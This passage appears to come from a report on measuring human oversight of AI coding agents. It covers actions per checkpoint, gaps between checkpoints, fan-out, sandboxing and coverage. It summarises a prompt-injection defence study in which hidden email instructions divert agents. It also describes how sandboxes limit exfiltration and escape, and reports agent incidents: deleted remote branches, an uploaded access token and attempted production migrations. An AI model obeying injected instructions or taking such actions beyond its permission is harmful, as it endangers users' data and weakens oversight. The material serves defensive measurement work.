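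Some of these runs are scheduled jobs with no one present to respond. They should stay in the data as a separate group, because a developer ignoring an agent calls for a different remedy than a job no one could have answered. Jellyfish Research notes that the telemetry has no direct field for how a run started, and Jellyfish didn't try to infer this from other fields.

Finally, people often review the work outside the agent's log. If the developer reads the diff on GitHub, the agent's log contains 25 checkpoints instead of 26 for Set-up A, and nine instead of ten for Set-up B. The analyst would also miss the only review of the merge. With detailed logging on, Claude Code records the identifier of each commit (a saved set of code changes) that the agent makes from the command line. The analyst can use this identifier to find the matching review on GitHub. Conversations in a corridor or a chat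 channel leave no such link, so the company has to record them by hand or accept that the count is a minimum.

### Why settings are not a measurement

Reading a company's permission settings is much easier than collecting all this data, but the settings only describe when the harness is supposed to prompt for approval. Actual checkpoints can differ a lot. In Set-up A, the developer's settings file might still list Manual mode as the default at minute 200, even though nobody has seen a prompt for 90 minutes.

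Loose permission settings are common, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. By June, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for Bash, the tool that runs shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run freely, which in practice permits almost anything. Users also started 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks bypassed.

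These figures are good evidence that many users had turned off many prompts, but they can't be converted into a checkpoint density. The first is a share of users and the last is a share of sessions, so they can't be added together. A user with an allow-rule may still answer dozens of prompts about other tools, and a session that starts with checks bypassed can still include other checkpoints, such as a diff review. The developer can also change the mode partway through a session, which Claude Code logs as a separate event.

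The effect of a rule also depends on the mode. In Auto mode, Claude Code sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code and sends the calls they covered to the classifier, but it leaves the settings file unchanged. If a developer with a rule allowing Python moves from Manual to Auto mode, the rules will look the same in an audit, even though a classifier now reviews calls that used to run unchecked. The number of human checkpoints may fall at the same time.

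## Counting agent actions per checkpoint

The simplest measure to take from the log is the number of actions the agent takes for each human checkpoint:

actions per checkpoint = tool calls ÷ human checkpoints

Actions per checkpoint is the inverse of checkpoint density, so a lower number means more frequent checkpoints. Set-up A of the billing example has 26 checkpoints in 400 tool calls, or 15.4 actions per checkpoint. Set-up B has 10 checkpoints, or 40 actions per checkpoint. By this measure, A looks more than two and a half times as closely overseen as B, but a person sees only three of the 12 consequential operations in time in A, compared with nine in B. The measure gives every call the same weight, so reading a file counts as much as deploying the payment service.

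The average also doesn't show how the checkpoints are spread. If the agent makes a steady two calls per minute, A has one checkpoint per 8.8 calls up to minute 110, then none until the diff review 180 calls later. The longest run of calls without a checkpoint in B is about 44. Reporting the longest run beside the average takes little extra work, and here the two measures rank A and B in opposite orders.

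### Averaging over many sessions

A company usually wants one figure for many sessions and can calculate it in more than one way. Suppose a team runs nine short sessions, each with 10 tool calls and 5 checkpoints, and one long session like Set-up B.

| Method | Calculation | Actions per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio | 490 calls ÷ 55 checkpoints | 8.9 |
| Mean of the session ratios | (9 × 2 + 40) ÷ 10 | 5.8 |
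| Median of the session ratios | The middle of the ten values | 2 |

The pooled ratio describes the team's agent work as a whole, 82% of which comes from the single long session. The mean and median describe sessions, most of which are short. The mean is 5.8 if an analyst averages actions per checkpoint across the ten sessions, but 2.2 if they average checkpoints per action and invert the result. The pooled ratio is 8.9 either way, which makes it the better headline figure, with the median next to it to show what an ordinary session looks like.

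A pooled ratio can still mislead when the mix of work changes. If the team adds a second long session, the ratio rises from 8.9 to 13.7, even though each kind of session is supervised as before. Longer and harder jobs also tend to get less supervision per action. In data from its API, Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A team's ratio may therefore rise when it moves on to harder work, even if its supervision rules stay the same.

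Sessions with no checkpoint have no ratio, because the calculation would divide by zero. Many spreadsheets drop such rows or show an error. Suppose the team also has an eleventh session, with 300 calls and no checkpoint. The mean of the remaining ratios stays at 5.8. The pooled ratio rises to 14.4, which at least reflects the extra work, but a reader can't tell from it that one session had no human involvement. The analyst should report separately that one session in 11, containing 38% of all tool calls, had no checkpoint. The median can still be calculated by ranking sessions without checkpoints above all the others, as long as they are a minority.

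### Approvals per completed task

Counting per task avoids having to define a single action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, by a team mostly at Microsoft, proposes two per-task measures. It studies a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent will read. The defence labels data as trusted or untrusted. The agent can take a consequential action without human approval only if no untrusted data could have influenced the decision, or if it is sending data to people already allowed to read it.

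The two measures are "HITL load", where HITL stands for human-in-the-loop, and "TCR@k", the task completion rate with at most k approvals per task:

HITL load = v₁ + v₂ + … + v_S

TCR@k = (tasks completed with v ≤ k) ÷ n

Here v is the number of calls in a task that need approval, S is the number of tasks the agent completes and n is the number it attempts. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 1 and 5 approvals, and fails the fourth after asking for approval 12 times. Its HITL load is 6, because the load excludes requests from the failed task. TCR@0 is 25%, TCR@1 is 50% and TCR@5 is 75%. TCR@∞, which allows unlimited approvals, is also 75%.

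The researchers tested four agent designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks in banking, Slack, travel and a workspace of emails and files. "Basic" asks before every consequential call. "Basic-IFC" is the same agent with the data labels added, so it asks only when a call fails the policy check. FIDES, an earlier design, also hides untrusted text from the model that plans the work. Prudentia, the paper's own design, builds on FIDES and tells the model what the policies are, so that it can plan around them. These are the results with GPT-5, averaged over five runs:

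| Design | Tasks completed, unlimited approvals | HITL load | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| Basic-IFC | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Prudentia needs about a seventh of the approvals that Basic needs and completes more tasks. The agents in the first two rows complete the same share of tasks and differ only in when they have to ask for approval, so the change in rules removes about 12 approvals.

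HITL load counts approvals only in completed tasks, so an agent can have a lower load because it fails more often. With GPT-4o, an older model, FIDES has the lowest load, at 7.8, against 23.8 for Prudentia and 39.4 for Basic-IFC. But FIDES completes only 56.3% of the tasks, while Basic-IFC completes 72.2%, so some of the difference in load comes from the tasks FIDES fails. An agent that completed nothing would have a load of zero. Dividing the load by the number of completed tasks, as the paper does in an appendix, helps a little but still ignores the failures.

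TCR@k counts failed tasks in the denominator and, unlike a single load figure, shows that the better design can depend on how many approvals a company will tolerate. With GPT-4o and no approvals, FIDES completes 50.3% of tasks and Basic-IFC 38.4%. If a person may approve one call per task, FIDES completes 54.6% and Basic-IFC 66.6%.

No person approved anything in these experiments. The researchers counted the calls that would have needed approval and assumed a human would say yes. They limit the load to completed tasks because in most failed runs the agent kept repeating actions that broke the policy, and a real user would probably have given up on it. This is a sensible way to estimate the demand for approvals, but for their security results on AgentDojo they also assume that a person would review and stop any harmful call caused by an injection. Their imagined reviewer judges every call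 correctly, although they warn of prompt fatigue. HITL load and TCR@k therefore measure how often an agent would need a person, but not how well that person would decide.

On WASP, a benchmark that uses simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the Basic agent needed between 1.0 and 3.7 per task on average, depending on the site and model. Prudentia also resisted every attack, whereas injected instructions diverted the Basic agent in 15% to 61% of cases. Zero approvals was easier to achieve on these tasks because the user always asked the agent to post a comment or upvote a post, so it never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do. The Basic agent's approval count is also inflated, because clicking, typing and going back a page were classed as consequential, and a browser agent may need several such actions to post one comment.

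### One endorsement or ten approvals

Besides asking a person to approve a call, Prudentia can ask them to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label from untrusted to trusted. Much of its advantage on tasks that depend on untrusted text comes from these endorsements. In the paper's example, a harmless email contains a to-do list of ten items, each of which requires a consequential call. The person has to approve all ten calls unless they endorse the email, in which case the agent carries out the items without asking again.

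Suppose the whole job takes 11 tool calls, one to fetch the email and ten to do the work. Ten separate approvals give 1.1 actions per checkpoint, while a single endorsement gives 11. The person answers a different question in each case, so a 90% drop in checkpoints doesn't necessarily mean a 90% drop in oversight.

Someone who endorses the email judges whether its contents are a safe basis for action. They can read all ten items together and may notice that item seven, "forward the payroll file to this address", doesn't belong, but they can't see how the agent will carry out the items. If item three is "pay Sam's invoice" and the agent later pays the wrong Sam, the endorsement wouldn't have prevented it. Someone who approves the calls one at a time could see the wrong name on the payment, if they are still reading each request by then. They may be less likely to notice something odd about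 the list as a whole, since each request shows only part of it.

Endorsement protects well against injected instructions but poorly against the agent's own mistakes. The researchers state that their method can replace human approval for security purposes but not in general, because it can't prevent errors such as hallucinations or a misread task. They also decided against an equivalent shortcut for private data, in which one decision would have released a document for all later use. They kept separate approvals for calls that share private data, because whether sharing is appropriate depends on the situation.

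The count also depends on choices the agent makes. In one AgentDojo task, the user wants a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. Prudentia reads the untrusted calendar entries and email without asking for endorsement because it plans no consequential calls afterwards. It finishes the task with no human decisions. Asking for endorsement would have added a checkpoint without protecting the user from anything.

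For now, this comparison matters mainly in research. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 production systems they examined let users label data as trusted. They write that a single request to Claude Code, such as "refactor the authentication module", can trigger dozens of prompts. If products adopt endorsement, their actions per checkpoint will rise sharply, and a log that doesn't distinguish endorsements from approvals will make this look like a sharp drop in oversight.

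### Changes that move the number

The number of tool calls depends on how the agent packages its work. Suppose the agent in Set-up A writes scripts that each do the work of four calls, and the developer has the same 26 checkpoints. The log then contains 100 calls, and actions per checkpoint fall from 15.4 to 3.8. The supervision looks four times as close, even though the agent has done the same things to the same files and databases and the developer has made the same decisions.

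The number can also rise because the agent adds steps that change nothing outside it. On AgentDojo's banking tasks with the model o4-mini, Basic-IFC averaged 2.6 turns (round trips between model and tools) and Prudentia averaged 7.9. Prudentia used the extra turns to explain plans and send untrusted text to a separate, isolated model. If each design had asked for one approval per task, these internal steps alone would have made Prudentia appear to do three times as much work per approval. Comparisons over time are safest within one agent and one software version, but even then a new model may use fewer calls for the same job.

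Sandboxing changes the number of actions per checkpoint by removing checkpoints, but it also changes what the agent can do. A sandbox is a set of limits, enforced by the operating system, on the files and servers that the agent's commands can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code and reported that it had cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. By default, commands inside the sandbox can change files only in the working directory and reach only approved servers. The limits also cover any script a command starts. If the agent tries to go beyond them, the user receives a request and can refuse it.

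Cutting prompts by 84% would leave Set-up A with about four of its 24. Adding the plan approval and diff review gives six checkpoints, so actions per checkpoint would rise from 15.4 to about 67. The developer would make far fewer decisions, but the sandbox would make it much harder for an agent hijacked by a malicious web page to send the company's access keys to a stranger. Anthropic stresses that the sandbox must limit both network and file access. Otherwise, the agent could use an open network to send out any sensitive file it can read, or use unrestricted file access to tamper with the system and escape the sandbox.

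A sandbox doesn't make the remaining work safe. The agent could still write faulty billing code inside the working directory, or damage the live customer database if that server is on the approved list. Anthropic's post also gives no sample size, time period or count of harmful actions, so the 84% is evidence that prompts fell, but the company's claim that the reduction is safe rests on the sandbox's design. In a later engineering post, Anthropic describes such limits as supervising what the agent can do rather than what it does, and reports that many of its most surprising security failures have occurred in this kind of protection.

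Replacing the person with software also removes checkpoints. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mode of OpenAI's Codex in which a separate agent decides whether an action may cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI reports that sessions in this mode stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often than in manual mode. A model still reviews actions at the boundary, which doesn't happen with a sandbox alone. A developer who clicked "allow everything" could raise the number of actions per checkpoint just as much, with neither a sandbox nor a reviewer. Anyone who reports a rise in actions per checkpoint should therefore say what, if anything, replaced the missing checkpoints.

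### Published figures from real use

The closest published figure to actions per checkpoint comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. A typical session had about four prompts.

A prompt in this study is an instruction, which isn't the same as a checkpoint. The opening request comes before the agent has done any work, so at most three of the prompts in a session with four prompts and 40 actions can be checkpoints, which gives about 13 actions per checkpoint. If the user also approved ten permission requests, there would be 13 checkpoints and about three actions per checkpoint. The study's average of ten actions per prompt is consistent with either count. The average leaves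 out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity and which probably has the fewest checkpoints.

The study suggests that a high number of actions per checkpoint is not necessarily bad. A prompt from a user whom Claude rated a novice at the task led to about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert, and expert sessions were more than twice as likely to reach a success that the researchers could verify. Experts may give clearer instructions that let the agent do more work. But this gap in actions overstates the effect of expertise. After adjusting for the type of work, the value of the task, the model and other factors, the researchers found 9% more actions for each step on their five-point expertise scale, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert.

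Transcripts, like the exported events, can contain prompts that no person wrote. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns that when people use Claude Code to start further sessions, its messages may look just like ones a person typed. A check of 100 messages from the most advanced user in that analysis found no obvious errors, so the problem was probably small there. It could be larger at a company where agents routinely start other agents.

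Anthropic's figures for its own staff show how much the choice of event matters. In a study of 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts, Anthropic reported that human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 in February 2025 to 4.1 in August, while the average longest run of tool calls rose from 9.8 to 21.2. It later reported that "interventions" per session fell from 5.4 in August to 3.3 in December. The August figure for interventions is higher than the one for human turns, which would be impossible if every intervention were a typed message and the two samples were alike. Either "intervention" includes something else, such as approvals or interruptions, or the company drew the samples or defined a session differently.

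A count per session also doesn't adjust for how much work a session contains. If the number of tool calls per session stayed constant, the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 would mean 64% more actions per intervention. The increase would be larger if sessions grew longer as the agent improved, but there might be no increase if users split their work into shorter sessions.

OpenAI's figure, an intervention in over half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, is a share of tasks. Those are hours of human work, so they don't show how long the agent ran or how many calls it made. The company also leaves out tasks whose outcome its classifier couldn't determine. (Its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday measures running time and involves no checkpoints.)

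The share of tasks with at least one intervention rises with task length, even when the agent needs help at a constant rate. Suppose each tool call has a 1% chance of prompting an intervention. A task with 20 calls then has an 18% chance of at least one intervention, and a task with 100 calls has a 63% chance. A higher share on longer tasks therefore doesn't show that the agent needs more help per call.

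The table applies these definitions to Set-up A, assuming that the developer wrote one opening request, approved everything and changed nothing.

| Measure | Published figure | Set-up A |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per prompt, Anthropic users | About 10 | 400 |
| Human turns per transcript, Anthropic staff | 4.1 in August 2025 | 1 |
| Longest run of tool calls, Anthropic staff | 21.2 in August 2025 | About 180, or 400 if approvals don't break a run |
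| Interventions per session, Anthropic staff | 3.3 in December 2025 | 0, or 26 if approvals count |
| Successful tasks with an intervention, OpenAI researchers | Over half of 4–8 hour tasks | 0%, or 100% if approvals count |

Set-up A looks almost unsupervised in the first row but, if approvals count as checkpoints, very heavily supervised in the last two. An outside reader can't convert one published figure into another, because none of the companies reports tool calls, prompts, approvals and corrections for the same set of sessions.

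## Measuring the time between checkpoints

Measuring time as well is useful because a count of tool calls changes whenever the agent divides the same work into calls differently. A gap is the agent working time between one checkpoint and the next. It shows how long a mistake could continue before a person had a chance to stop it. In Set-up A of the billing example, the longest gap begins when the developer answers the last prompt at minute 110 and ends with the diff review at minute 200.

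### Three clocks

The length of an agent's job can be measured in three ways. Elapsed time runs from start to finish, including any time the agent spends waiting for a person. Agent working time excludes those waits. The third measure is the time a skilled person would need to do the same work. The three differ widely for Set-up A, assuming a developer would need two weeks to replace the billing system by hand.

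| Clock | Set-up A | What it helps to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 245 minutes | When the job will be finished |
| Agent working time | 200 minutes | How long the agent works between checkpoints |
| Skilled person's time | 80 hours | How difficult the job is |

The best-known time figure for AI agents uses the third clock. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, define a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR explains in the FAQ of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the horizon is not how long an agent can act autonomously, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) also acknowledges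 that its tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person. The time horizon therefore doesn't measure how often someone would need to step in.

People who work with agents also confuse the time a task takes a human with the time an agent spends running. Jellyfish Research took METR's trend to mean that agents would be able to run for up to four hours on a single task by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says METR found that Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. News reports can be misread in the same way. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's claim that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. If those are hours of human work, as in OpenAI's September report, the agents may have run for far less than two hours.

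### How long Claude Code works in one turn

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy measures how long each Claude Code turn lasts, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable.

The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. At about four turns per session, a turn that long occurs roughly once every 250 sessions, so the rise concerns unusual uses of the product.

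The figure then fell somewhat from mid-January, and Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes when comparing its results with METR's. Anthropic suggests two reasons for the decline. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and people returning from the holidays may have moved from open-ended hobby projects to more defined work. Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reads the same chart as showing a rebound after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6.

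Several other things affect turn duration. More capable models and subagents tend to shorten turns, because a better model may finish the same work sooner and subagents can do parts of it at the same time. More ambitious tasks lengthen turns. New users tend to give the agent less freedom, so they can keep the typical turn short even if every existing user is delegating more. Anthropic can't separate these effects and says it measures only their net result.

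Anthropic argues that better models alone don't explain the rise in the 99.9th percentile, because they would have produced sudden jumps and the rise was smooth across model releases. But its chart shows a seven-day rolling average, which blurs jumps, and users may take weeks to try longer jobs on a new model. When Jellyfish Research separated its data by model, it found that the 99.9th percentile for Opus 4.7 spiked above 150 minutes soon after people adopted it, then settled near 90 by late April 2026. Jellyfish had found 70 to 100 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the spike doesn't show a lasting increase.

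Anthropic also concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. It contrasts the 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warns that the two are not directly comparable. Much of the gap could arise because the 42 minutes measures how long the agent works, while METR's estimate is based on how long tasks take people. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes.

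Newer figures also show that most turns are short and a few are much longer. Across Jellyfish Research's customers, the median turn lasted one minute, the 99th percentile 27 minutes and the 99.9th percentile 94 minutes. The company adds one minute to every duration, so no turn can be shorter than that, which makes the median less informative than it looks. It also counts each turn as lasting until the user's next input, so an agent that finished while the user was away may appear to have worked longer.

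*SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of coding sessions from real users, gives a 99.9th percentile turn length of 55 minutes for January to September 2026. The median stayed fairly stable, while the longest turns fluctuated. The shares of turns in which the agent stopped by itself, the user interrupted or the user pushed back also remained relatively stable. None of this suggests that the sharp rise of late 2025 continued through 2026, although the three datasets cover different users and don't define a turn in exactly the same way.

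### Why a turn is not always a gap

A permission prompt that the user answers ends a gap, but it doesn't end a turn in Anthropic's study. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so many of the measured turns probably contained several gaps. All of Set-up A is one turn with 25 gaps. Anthropic measured elapsed time, so a turn may also include time when a prompt sat unanswered while the user was away.

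A gap can also be longer than a turn. Suppose the agent works for 10 minutes, stops to ask for a test result, and works for another 10 minutes after the user pastes it in. Unless the user also redirects the work, the stop isn't a checkpoint, so the two turns form one gap of 20 minutes.

Turn durations and the gaps between checkpoints have probably become more alike since Auto mode became the default. In this mode, according to Anthropic, Claude Code returns to manual approvals only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, although Claude may also ask the user directly after a block. A 20-minute turn that used to contain four evenly spaced approval prompts, and so five gaps of four minutes, can now be a single 20-minute gap. The turn's duration would be the same even though the gap is five times as long. Measuring gaps therefore requires the time of each checkpoint,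 which turn durations don't provide.

### Mean, time-weighted and longest gap

The simplest summary is the mean:

mean gap = total working time ÷ number of gaps

Set-up A has 24 gaps of 4.6 minutes and one of 90, which total 200 minutes and have a mean of 8.0. Set-up B has nine gaps of 22.2 minutes each. The mean makes A look almost three times as closely supervised, even though A's agent spent nearly half its working time in a single gap.

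The mean misleads because it gives each gap equal weight, however much of the work happened in it. Weighting each gap by its length instead gives the average length of the gap around a randomly chosen minute of the run. In Set-up A, the 90-minute gap takes up 45% of the 200-minute run, and the other 55% is spent in gaps of 4.6 minutes. The time-weighted average is therefore 0.45 × 90 + 0.55 × 4.6, or about 43.0 minutes.

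The same steps work for any set of gaps. If a run lasts G minutes in total, a gap of g minutes contains a random minute with probability g ÷ G. Multiplying this probability by the gap's length gives g² ÷ G, and adding up the results for all n gaps gives:

time-weighted gap = (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_n²) ÷ (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n)

In Set-up B, every gap lasts 22.2 minutes, so a random minute always falls in a gap of that length. The ranking of the two set-ups reverses.

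| Measure | Set-up A | Set-up B |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints per hour of agent work | 7.8 | 3.0 |
| Mean gap | 8.0 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Median gap | 4.6 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Time-weighted gap | 43.0 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Longest gap | 90 minutes | 22.2 minutes |
| Share of working time in gaps over 30 minutes | 45% | 0% |

The average wait from a random moment to the next checkpoint is half the time-weighted gap, because a random moment falls, on average, halfway through its gap. If the agent goes wrong at a random moment, it works for another 21.5 minutes on average in Set-up A, and 11.1 minutes in Set-up B, before a person has a chance to notice.

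The time-weighted gap is very sensitive to missing data. Suppose the developer in Set-up A also reviewed the work over a chat channel at minute 155, but the log did not record it. Including that review would split the 90-minute gap in two and reduce the time-weighted gap from 43.0 to 22.8 minutes, close to the figure for Set-up B. The mean gap would fall only slightly, from 8.0 to 7.7 minutes. Before publishing a high time-weighted gap, an analyst should ask the people involved whether anyone checked the work during the longest gaps.

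The longest gap is also worth reporting because it is easy to understand and check against the log. But the more sessions a company runs, the longer its longest gap is likely to be, even if supervision stays the same. For a large collection of sessions, it is better to find the longest gap in each session and report the median and maximum of those gaps. The share of working time that falls in gaps over a chosen limit is also easy to compare, provided the analyst sets the limit before looking at the data.

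The start and end of a run also need a rule. The opening request isn't a checkpoint, so the first gap starts when the agent starts work. If nobody reviews the result, the last gap ends when the agent stops, and the analyst should mark it as having no checkpoint at the end. A program that measures only from one checkpoint to the next would leave out this last gap. Without its diff review, Set-up A would then have a mean and longest gap of 4.6 minutes, because the program would leave out the 90 unreviewed minutes.

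Under this rule, a session with no checkpoints counts as one gap lasting the whole session. That gap is included in the average, whereas actions per checkpoint can't be calculated for such a session.

### Several agents at once

When agents run in parallel, analysts should report agent-minutes as well as the clock time between checkpoints, because clock time alone doesn't show how much work has piled up for the person to review. Four agents left alone for 20 minutes do 80 agent-minutes of work, and someone willing to review 20 minutes of one agent's work may only skim when there is four times as much.

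Analysts should measure the gaps between checkpoints separately for each agent. If a person checks four agents in rotation, one every five minutes, the combined log shows a checkpoint every five minutes, but each agent goes 20 minutes between checkpoints. Subagents can cause the same error. Approving a command from the main agent ends the main agent's gap, but it doesn't end a subagent's gap unless the developer also saw some of the subagent's work and could change it.

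To combine the agents, the analyst can apply the time-weighted formula to all their gaps together, which gives the average length of the gap containing a randomly chosen minute of agent work. An agent that runs for three hours without a checkpoint therefore counts for more than one that runs for three minutes.

### Neglect time and fan-out

Researchers who study how people control robots developed measures of this kind more than 20 years ago. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) defines neglect time as how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. In the paper's example, an operator sets the direction of a simple robot and can neglect it until it hits a tree or a rock and stops.

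Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working well again. Olsen and Goodrich prefer the term "interaction effort", because much of the work happens in the operator's head and is hard to time. It includes choosing which robot to help, working out what has happened to it, planning what it should do next and giving the instruction. The two quantities determine how much of the operator's time one robot takes up, and how many robots the operator could handle, which is called fan-out:

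attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand = (interaction time + neglect time) ÷ interaction time

If an agent can work for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, it takes up a fifth of a person's time, so the fan-out is 5. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) instead divides the time a robot is active by the interaction time, which gives 20 ÷ 5, or 4, for an agent that waits while the person decides. The results are compatible because, with five such agents, four would be working and one waiting at any moment.

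A gap is how long a person left the agent alone, whereas neglect time is how long they could have left it alone without the work suffering. The 90-minute gap in Set-up A was harmless if the agent would have worked well for two hours, but risky if it tended to go off course after 30 minutes. The log records the gap, but someone has to judge the quality of the work to find the neglect time.

Neglect time was hard to measure even with simple robots. Olsen and Wood first placed robots at random in a simulated world and timed how long they kept making progress. This overestimated how long users left the robots alone, because people anticipated problems and stepped in early, or didn't trust the robot with a distant goal. Gaps in an agent's log also depend on the user's trust, so longer gaps may reflect a better agent or just a more trusting user.

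Olsen and Wood then tested their formula with eight people, who used up to 18 simulated robots to find ten targets in mazes as quickly as possible. Average fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at the first obstacle, 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a path around them. All three types had the same controls, so the interaction effort calculated from the formula should have been the same for each. They found no statistically significant difference, although a test with eight people could easily miss a small one. The formula worked less well when fan-out was close to one and the operator was busy with a single robot.

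Fan-out also doesn't show how the checkpoints are spread. In Set-up A, the developer spends 45 minutes on the plan, the prompts and the diff. The developer in Set-up B also spends 45 minutes if the plan and diff take the same time as in A and each of the eight gates takes 90 seconds. If all 200 working minutes count as time the agents could safely work alone, fan-out is 245 ÷ 45, or 5.4, in both set-ups. Yet A's developer would have to switch back to this agent 24 times in 110 minutes. The time needed to remember what the agent was doing would probably make it much harder to look after four others.

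Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the measure assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next in sequence and there are no false alarms. Coding agents don't take turns, so three may ask for approval in the same minute. Two then have to wait, or carry on unsupervised if the checkpoints are non-blocking.

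More capable agents won't necessarily raise fan-out either. METR's note on time horizons predicts that an agent needing half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways that each take more human work to fix. If neglect time doubles from 20 to 40 minutes while interaction time doubles from 5 to 10, fan-out stays at 5.

The formula also explains part of a finding by Jellyfish Research. In 83% of the longest turns, the person was active for no more than 30% of the time, compared with 9% of turns in the bottom 90% by length. Even if people behaved identically in every turn, they would be active for a smaller share of the longer ones, because a one-minute instruction takes up half of a two-minute exchange but 1% of a 100-minute one. The difference does not necessarily mean that people neglect the riskiest runs.

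### OpenAI's agent-workdays

OpenAI has published a figure that resembles fan-out. In mid-August 2026, its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every eight-hour workday of human labour. Before June, total agent runtime was below total human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day and notes that several agents can contribute to those hours at once.

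A single agent running day and night would complete three agent-workdays every 24 hours, most of them while its user was at home, so the ratio doesn't mean that a typical researcher supervises three agents. The average may also depend heavily on a few people. The median researcher, ranked by agent usage, used over $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. Spending isn't the same as runtime, but a difference this large suggests that many researchers are well below 3.1.

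OpenAI also reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. This count uses each day's peak and includes subagents, so a researcher who started one agent that briefly launched three subagents could be counted. The count doesn't measure how many separate tasks people are trying to follow.

OpenAI doesn't report how often researchers checked on the agents, so neither figure gives the time between checkpoints. An total of 24.8 agent-hours would average about 30 agent-minutes per checkpoint if there were 50 checkpoints, and about five agent-hours if there were five.

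### What time cannot show

All these measures count a minute of reading files the same as a minute of deploying software. In Set-up B, the migration script carries out three consequential operations that nobody sees, although no gap is longer than 22.2 minutes. Short gaps are most useful against harm that builds up, such as an hour spent on the wrong approach. An agent can delete a database in a few seconds, so even a five-minute gap is too long to prevent that.

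The time between checkpoints can include minutes when the agent does no work. Jellyfish Research studied why the longest sessions took so long and found that work on user interfaces and data pipelines mostly involved waiting for other software to finish. Work on authentication, which controls who can log in, had the least idle time. The company inferred this partly from the text of code changes, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows that an agent could do far more in 90 minutes without a checkpoint when working on authentication than when working on a user interface.

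Measuring gaps in time also favours fast agents. Olsen and Goodrich warned that a designer could increase a robot's neglect time by slowing it down, since it would then take longer to reach an obstacle. Speeding up a language model shortens the gaps instead. Anthropic offers a mode for Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as fast. If everything in Set-up B sped up by that factor, its gaps would shrink from 22.2 to 8.9 minutes, with the same tool calls and the same ten decisions. A comparison of gaps before and after a model change should therefore also give the number of tool calls in the longest gap, which is about 44 in B at either speed and 180 in A.

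## Measuring how many consequential operations a person reviews

Coverage is the share of consequential operations that a person saw and could stop before they took effect. Unlike counts of tool calls or minutes, it excludes harmless work. In the billing example, coverage is 25% in Set-up A (three of the 12 consequential operations) and 75% in Set-up B (nine of the 12). Both figures depend on which operations the company classified as consequential.

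### What makes an operation consequential

How consequential an operation is depends on whether anyone can undo it, whether it reaches outside the workspace, which access rights it uses or changes, and how much harm it could do. Anthropic's log of incidents with its own agents illustrates several of these properties. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches, or parallel versions of the code, from a remote repository. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to run migrations, which restructure stored data, on a production database.

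Reversibility can be hard to judge. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agent actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is restorable only if someone recorded the previous state in full, the agent can write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a customer fails the third condition even if the sender can delete the message.

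An undo command can also cause damage. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file and someone else edited it afterwards. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the later work every time.

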